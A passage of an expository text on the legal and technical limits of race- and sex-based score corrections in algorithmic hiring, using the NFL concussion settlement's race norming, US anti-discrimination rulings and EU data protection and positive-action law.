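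Legal scholars disagree about how safe the training-only approach is. Bent says the data repair in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* somewhat resembles banned norming. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, accept that leaving race out at the prediction stage looks more neutral, but warn that it can amount to disparate treatment in practice. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that these scholars wrongly start from the assumption that any use of race in building a model needs a special defence. The Court's remarks in *Ricci* about designing a fair test support that view, but they did not concern machine learning.

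Correcting only the training data also has a technical drawback, because Plečko and Meinshausen's guarantee requires corrected records at prediction time too. An employer who then uses applicants' actual scores may have removed bias from past hiring decisions, but not the effect of group membership on those scores.

### When group norms hurt the disadvantaged

The 1991 ban covers hiring and promotion, so race-based norms remained in use elsewhere. A settlement worth about a billion dollars compensated retired National Football League (NFL) players for brain injuries. Its claims process compared a player's scores on memory and reasoning tests with those of people of his own race.

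Scoring people against their own racial group raises Black test-takers' ranks when their group's mean is lower. This helps them in hiring, where employers select high ranks, but hurts them in dementia claims, where a low rank is needed to qualify for payment. Suppose the norms have a mean of 50 for White men and 42 for Black men, both with a standard deviation of 10, and a player must be in the bottom 5% to qualify. A score of 32 puts a White player in the bottom 4% and a Black player in the bottom 16%, so only the White player is paid.

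The medical purpose of race-based norms was to avoid diagnosing healthy Black patients as impaired. A doctor looking for dementia wants to know how far a person has declined. If nobody measured the person's earlier ability, the doctor uses the group's average as a guess. In the settlement, Black players could lose compensation when that guess was too low, because their decline looked smaller than it was.

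Two former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, challenged the practice in court in 2020. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, reports that some doctors used the norms on their own initiative, but others said settlement administrators had pushed them to. The NFL also appealed many claims in which doctors had not used the norms. In June 2021 the league promised to end the practice, and in March 2022 a judge approved a revised settlement that removed race from the scoring and allowed old claims to be rescored. By August 2022, more than 300 Black former players with previously failed claims had qualified for payments or treatment.

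The change shows that an analyst needs to know what a high or low score will be used for before deciding whom a correction helps. It does not support a general rule for or against norms.

### Using the attribute at decision time

Quantile matching normally requires each new applicant's group, because the same score has a different rank in each group. Leaving group membership out of a model can also hide useful information. Ho and Xiang imagine that taking optional computer science courses predicts job performance well for majority candidates but hardly at all for minority candidates, who avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. A model that doesn't use group membership would reject many good minority candidates for having taken too few of these courses.

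US law nevertheless rarely allows individuals to be treated according to group statistics. Women live longer than men on average, but the Supreme Court has ruled that an employer's pension plan may not charge them more or pay them less each month for that reason. In lending, Ho and Xiang conclude that separate credit cut-offs by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Government bodies must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In 2003 the Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, and in 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

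The law did not have to be this hostile to racial classification. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the 1989 report, contrasts the Justice Department's view that the law should be colour-blind with that of scholars such as Laurence Tribe, who wanted courts to ask whether a policy kept a historically oppressed group in a subordinate position. Within-group scoring might pass that test, although it is not colour-blind. Ho and Xiang describe how the courts turned sharply towards the colour-blind view.

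They see one remaining route for public bodies in government contracting cases, which allowed explicit racial remedies if the body had strong evidence of its own past discrimination and kept the remedy proportionate. Even if courts extended this reasoning to algorithms, it would rarely justify a full quantile map. If an agency's own discrimination caused 10 points of a 50-point gap, the argument would support correcting about 10 points, but the map removes all 50. The agency would also need causal evidence that quantile matching alone cannot supply.

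Two developments in 2025 made group-based corrections less attractive to US employers. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which reduces the official pressure to close gaps. The order does not repeal the disparate-impact provisions Congress wrote into Title VII, and workers can still sue. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group face the same standard as anyone else when they sue under Title VII, so those who lose a job because of a correction do not have to meet a higher one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) defends disparate-impact law because it encourages developers to test their systems and adjust training data and model design. Developers can make those adjustments without changing an applicant's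 score by race.

Employers in the European Union are subject to data protection law as well as equality law. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex is not on its list of specially protected data. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a narrow permission for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software. They could process specially protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. This permission suits an audit or the repair of training data better than a method that needs the race of every future applicant.

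Being allowed to hold the data does not entitle an employer to favour someone because of it. EU equality law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice has set limits. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference for equally qualified women in jobs where they were under-represented, provided that the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one. An employer who used a quantile map to move a woman ahead of a man with a higher actual score would probably have to persuade a court that the corrected score was the better measure of her qualifications, and equal rank within each sex would not prove that it was.
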